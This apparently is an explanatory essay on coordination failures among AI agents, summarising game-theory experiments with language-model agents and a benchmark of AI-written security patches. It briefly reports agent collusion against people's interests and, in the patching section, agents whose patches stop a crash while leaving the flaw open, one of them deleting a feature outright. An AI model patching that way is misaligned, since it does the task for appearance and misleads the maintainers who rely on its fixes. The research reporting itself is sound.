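*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides failures among AI agents into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents have compatible goals but fail to achieve them, as in the airline example. In conflict, their goals clash. In collusion, they cooperate against other people's interests, for instance by keeping prices high.

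Failures like these have happened outside simulations, but the clearest cases involve simpler programs. Hammond and colleagues cite the flash crash of May 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to one another and US share prices plunged, then mostly recovered within about half an hour. Regulators had the exchanges pause trading in any share whose price moved too fast, rather than try to correct every trading program.

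There is much less evidence from agents built on language models. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, mention that deployed driverless cars such as Waymo's have had trouble breaking ties, the kind of problem two vehicles face when they meet in a narrow tunnel. If both cars belong to one company, that company can change them both. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also came from a single company. A well-documented failure among agents that belong to several owners and each work as designed would be much stronger evidence, but it would be hard to recognise because each owner would have only part of the record.

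### What agents do when they watch each other

Experiments show that the way agents respond to each other can lower a group's results even when no agent is defective. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, play six games for 20 rounds each. The agents couldn't send messages, but the researchers varied how many of the others' past choices each agent could see.

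In one game, agents could keep their tokens or contribute them to a fund that benefited everyone. The group did best when agents couldn't see each other's choices, because agents that saw low contributions tended to copy them. In a variant where the fund paid out only if contributions reached a threshold, the group's total payoff was 3,628 with no information about individual agents and 2,793 with full information. More information also hurt the group in a game where agents had to avoid crowding the same bar. It generally helped, or made no difference, in games where the group benefited from agents copying each other.

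Ilami and Heydari tested one small model, with 12 runs per setting, and they caution that other models may behave differently.

Identical agents have trouble when they need to behave differently from one another. Suppose ten agents must choose whole numbers that add up to 55, and they are told only whether the total is too high or too low. If they all choose 5, the total is too low, and if they all move to 6, it is too high. They would reach 55 if five moved and five stayed, but copies that receive the same feedback tend to move together. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) tested groups of ten agents on a similar task. The written reasoning of the model Qwen3 often described the group's oscillation, but the model couldn't find a way to stop it.

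Better models may not solve this. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) reports that stronger models can make a group's results worse when the agents compete for a limited resource.

### Stag hunts among language models

The three travel vendors could escape their overload if they all changed at once. Human groups often fail at this in the laboratory, but some groups of AI agents do well. Ilami and Heydari tested ten copies of an AI agent in a stag hunt. Each agent earned 20 for hunting the stag if all ten did so, and nothing if any of the others didn't. Hunting a hare always earned 12. Hunting the stag was therefore worthwhile only if an agent was at least 60% confident that all nine others would join, or about 94% confident in each of them. The ten copies still settled on the stag, almost regardless of what they could see.

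*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models in a weak-link game based on the 1990 experiment. Ten players, apparently all running on the same model, each chose an effort from 0 to 10 and earned twice the group's lowest effort, minus their own effort. The players came close to the best outcome 64% of the time, whereas people in such games typically end up at an average effort of 3 or 4. The comparison is rough because the payoffs and number of rounds differ from those in the human experiments. The models may also have learned the best answer from their training data, since these games are famous.

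Groups of different models cooperate less unless they can communicate. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had versions of Mixtral, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek play a four-player stag hunt. Without messages, cooperation was 0% in groups with one model from each family and 52.2% in groups made up of two pairs, each from one family. When each agent could send a single word before choosing, cooperation rose to nearly 100% in both kinds of group. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) ran a similar game with messages and the same four model families, and all four agents cooperated in 77% of rounds.

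| Experiment | Players | Models in a group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilami and Heydari, stag hunt | 10 | Copies of one model | Better outcome in almost every condition |
| Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, weak-link game | 10 | Apparently copies of one model | 64% close to the best outcome |
| Madmoun and Lahlou, no messages | 4 | Four different models | 0% cooperation |
| Madmoun and Lahlou, no messages | 4 | Two same-family pairs | 52.2% cooperation |
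| Madmoun and Lahlou, one-word messages | 4 | Four different models | 96.7% cooperation |
| El Mir and colleagues, one-word messages | 4 | Four different models | 77% of rounds with all four cooperating |

The success with messages is encouraging, because real agents can often exchange them. But agents can freely send promises they don't have to keep. When El Mir and colleagues added one agent that always promised to hunt the stag and never did, group success fell to zero, as the rules guaranteed. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually gave up on the stag for good after the first broken promise, while Qwen and Llama usually kept trying. The models that kept trying earned 0.45 points a round, compared with 2.42 for those that gave up. A mixed group might therefore struggle to recover together even after the unreliable agent had been repaired.

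The same model's reaction can also vary between experiments. GPT-4o gave up permanently in every trial in one set of experiments, but in fewer than half the trials in another set with larger groups. A vendor therefore couldn't safely assume that a competitor's agent would behave as it had in a recent test.

### Copies and strangers

Two copies of a model can succeed by sharing an arbitrary habit. Hayler and colleagues isolated this with a small game. One agent, Alice, sees either a cat or a dog. Her partner, Bob, wins 10 points for the pair by naming the animal correctly and loses 10 by naming the wrong one. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, but the two have never agreed on what the light means. She can also give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal, which guarantees the pair a net 5 points.

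Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean "cat", so it did well when paired with itself. When GPT-5.2 played Bob in one game with Gemini, it took the light to mean "dog". Each model's written reasoning described its own interpretation as the usual or natural one. Pairs of different models scored well below the 5 points they could have guaranteed themselves. A developer who tested Gemini only with itself would have found nothing wrong.

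More reasoning didn't reliably help. It led Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to remove the wall more often, but it made some smaller models more likely to hallucinate a convention. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Giving every agent the same written principles for coordinating with strangers did help, and the pairs then consistently chose the safe 5 points. Those principles are in effect a small standard, so a vendor gains little from adopting them until other vendors do too.

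A larger experiment shows how one unfamiliar partner can disrupt a reliable group. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six agents 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, an agent could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool ended below 120, the agents risked losing everything they had kept. The pool reaches exactly 120 if all six agents contribute 2 units every round.

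Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed almost exactly the amount needed and never missed the target. When Qwen3-235B replaced one of them, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, which left the pool 2 units short. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to contribute slightly more than necessary, so they could still reach the target despite the same shortfall.

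Gemini's perfect record with copies of itself also had little to do with understanding the stakes. It contributed the same amount even when the risk of loss was zero and contributing could only lose it money. This habit worked well in the game as long as every player shared it.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), however, describes a benchmark in which language-model agents played as well with unfamiliar partners as with familiar ones, while agents trained by trial and error did much worse with unfamiliar partners. But the language models did poorly when success depended on working out what a partner believed, as it does when one vendor decides whether to trust another's agent.

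Agents with different owners may differ in more than their models. One company may tell its agent to minimise spending and another may tell its agent to finish quickly, and they may not share these instructions with each other. In the experiments above, agents mostly had the same rules and the same view of the payoffs, so even the experiments that mixed models probably understate how differently agents behave when separate companies run them.

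### Patches that stop the crash

AI agents are more promising for repairing ordinary faults. They can read a crash report, search the code and produce a patch within minutes, but it is much harder to tell whether the patch is right.

For *PATCHBENCH*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test from 213 security flaws in 32 open-source C and C++ projects, choosing flaws whose cause lies away from where the program crashes. To stop models from reproducing a published fix from memory, they moved each flaw into a newer version of its program and altered the surrounding code. Each agent received the code, the crash report, an input that causes the crash and the tools to rebuild the program. It could not search the web, and most agents had a budget of $5 per flaw.

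Many earlier evaluations accepted a patch if the original input no longer crashed the program. PatchBench also runs other inputs that trigger the same flaw, and compares the patched program's behaviour on harmless inputs with that of a copy the researchers repaired correctly. The patched program must still pass its own tests.

| Agent | Stops the original crash | Passes every check |
|---|---|---|
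| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis, built for a US government contest in automated patching | 92.0% | 48.4% |
| Average of all 11 agents tested | 83.1% | 45.3% |

About 39% of the Codex patches that stopped the crash were faulty. In half of those cases, Codex had added a check near the crash but left other routes to the flaw open. Another agent, Buttercup, prevented one crash by deleting the feature where it occurred.

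Raising Codex's budget from $5 to $25 increased its success rate only slightly, to 61.5%, and all 11 agents failed on 67 of the flaws. But the whole experiment cost about $6,500 for 2,343 attempts, or less than $3 each, so a maintainer can afford to discard several bad patches for each good one.

Shen and colleagues deliberately chose difficult flaws, so agents would probably do better on an ordinary sample. But the researchers also had a correctly repaired copy of each program for comparison, which the owner of a program with a newly discovered flaw doesn't have. Even with that advantage, they found on review that 7.1% of the Codex patches that had passed their checks left part of the cause in place.

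### Which steps get cheaper?

AI can also take on much larger changes than a security patch. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, has described using AI to port 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. Automated tools similarly made Y2K repairs far cheaper. Sumner's figure is one developer's account of one project, and it doesn't measure how quickly other people adopt the ported code.

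Across many developers, AI seems to have sped up writing code much more than releasing it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%. A release also needs someone to review the changes, test them and decide they are ready, and these tasks may take longer when there is more code to check.

The six steps of a repair benefit unequally.

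| Step | What AI can speed up | What can still hold it up |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the failure | Searching code and machines for flaws | Machines that nobody remembers or may inspect |
| Trace its cause | Searching one company's code and records | Getting records from other companies |
| Agree on a fix | Drafting and testing alternatives | Vendors that prefer different ones |
| Build it | Writing and testing patches | A maintainer's review and release |
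| Deploy it | Installing the fix and checking for problems | The owner's permission |
| Retire the old version | Finding old copies and moving their data | An owner who still wants the old version, or no owner at all |

If a repair takes 5 days to write, 5 to test and 50 to get approved and installed, writing it ten times faster shortens the total from 60 days to 55.5. Halving the time for approval and installation would save 25 days.

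Cheaper repairs can still change an operator's decision. In the earlier example of a hundred operators, adoption stalled at 20% because each of the remaining eighty would have gained 3 from a change that cost 3. If AI cut their cost to 2.9, all eighty would adopt. Lower costs would help much less with the format that was useless until everyone had it. Even after a 90% cut, each operator would need to be 96.5% confident that each of the others would adopt it, down from 98.8%.

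Whether an agent needs permission to act is partly a matter of choice. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that agents built for defence often need human approval to act, while those built for attack are more autonomous. A defender who installs a bad patch may cause the outage it was meant to prevent, whereas an attacker doesn't have to keep the target's business running and so loses little if an attempt fails.

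Owners can give agents permission in advance to install patches, as people do when they turn on automatic updates. An agent could then test a patch on a copy of the system, install it overnight and reverse it if something broke. This would help busy owners most. It wouldn't fix a forgotten server, because no one has given an agent access to it, and an outsider who repaired it without asking would be breaking in.

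When operators install a vendor's fix, they all run the same program, which the vendor can test and update. If each operator's agent writes its own patch instead, the vendor's next release may conflict with some of those patches, and two patched systems may no longer work together even though each passes its owner's tests.
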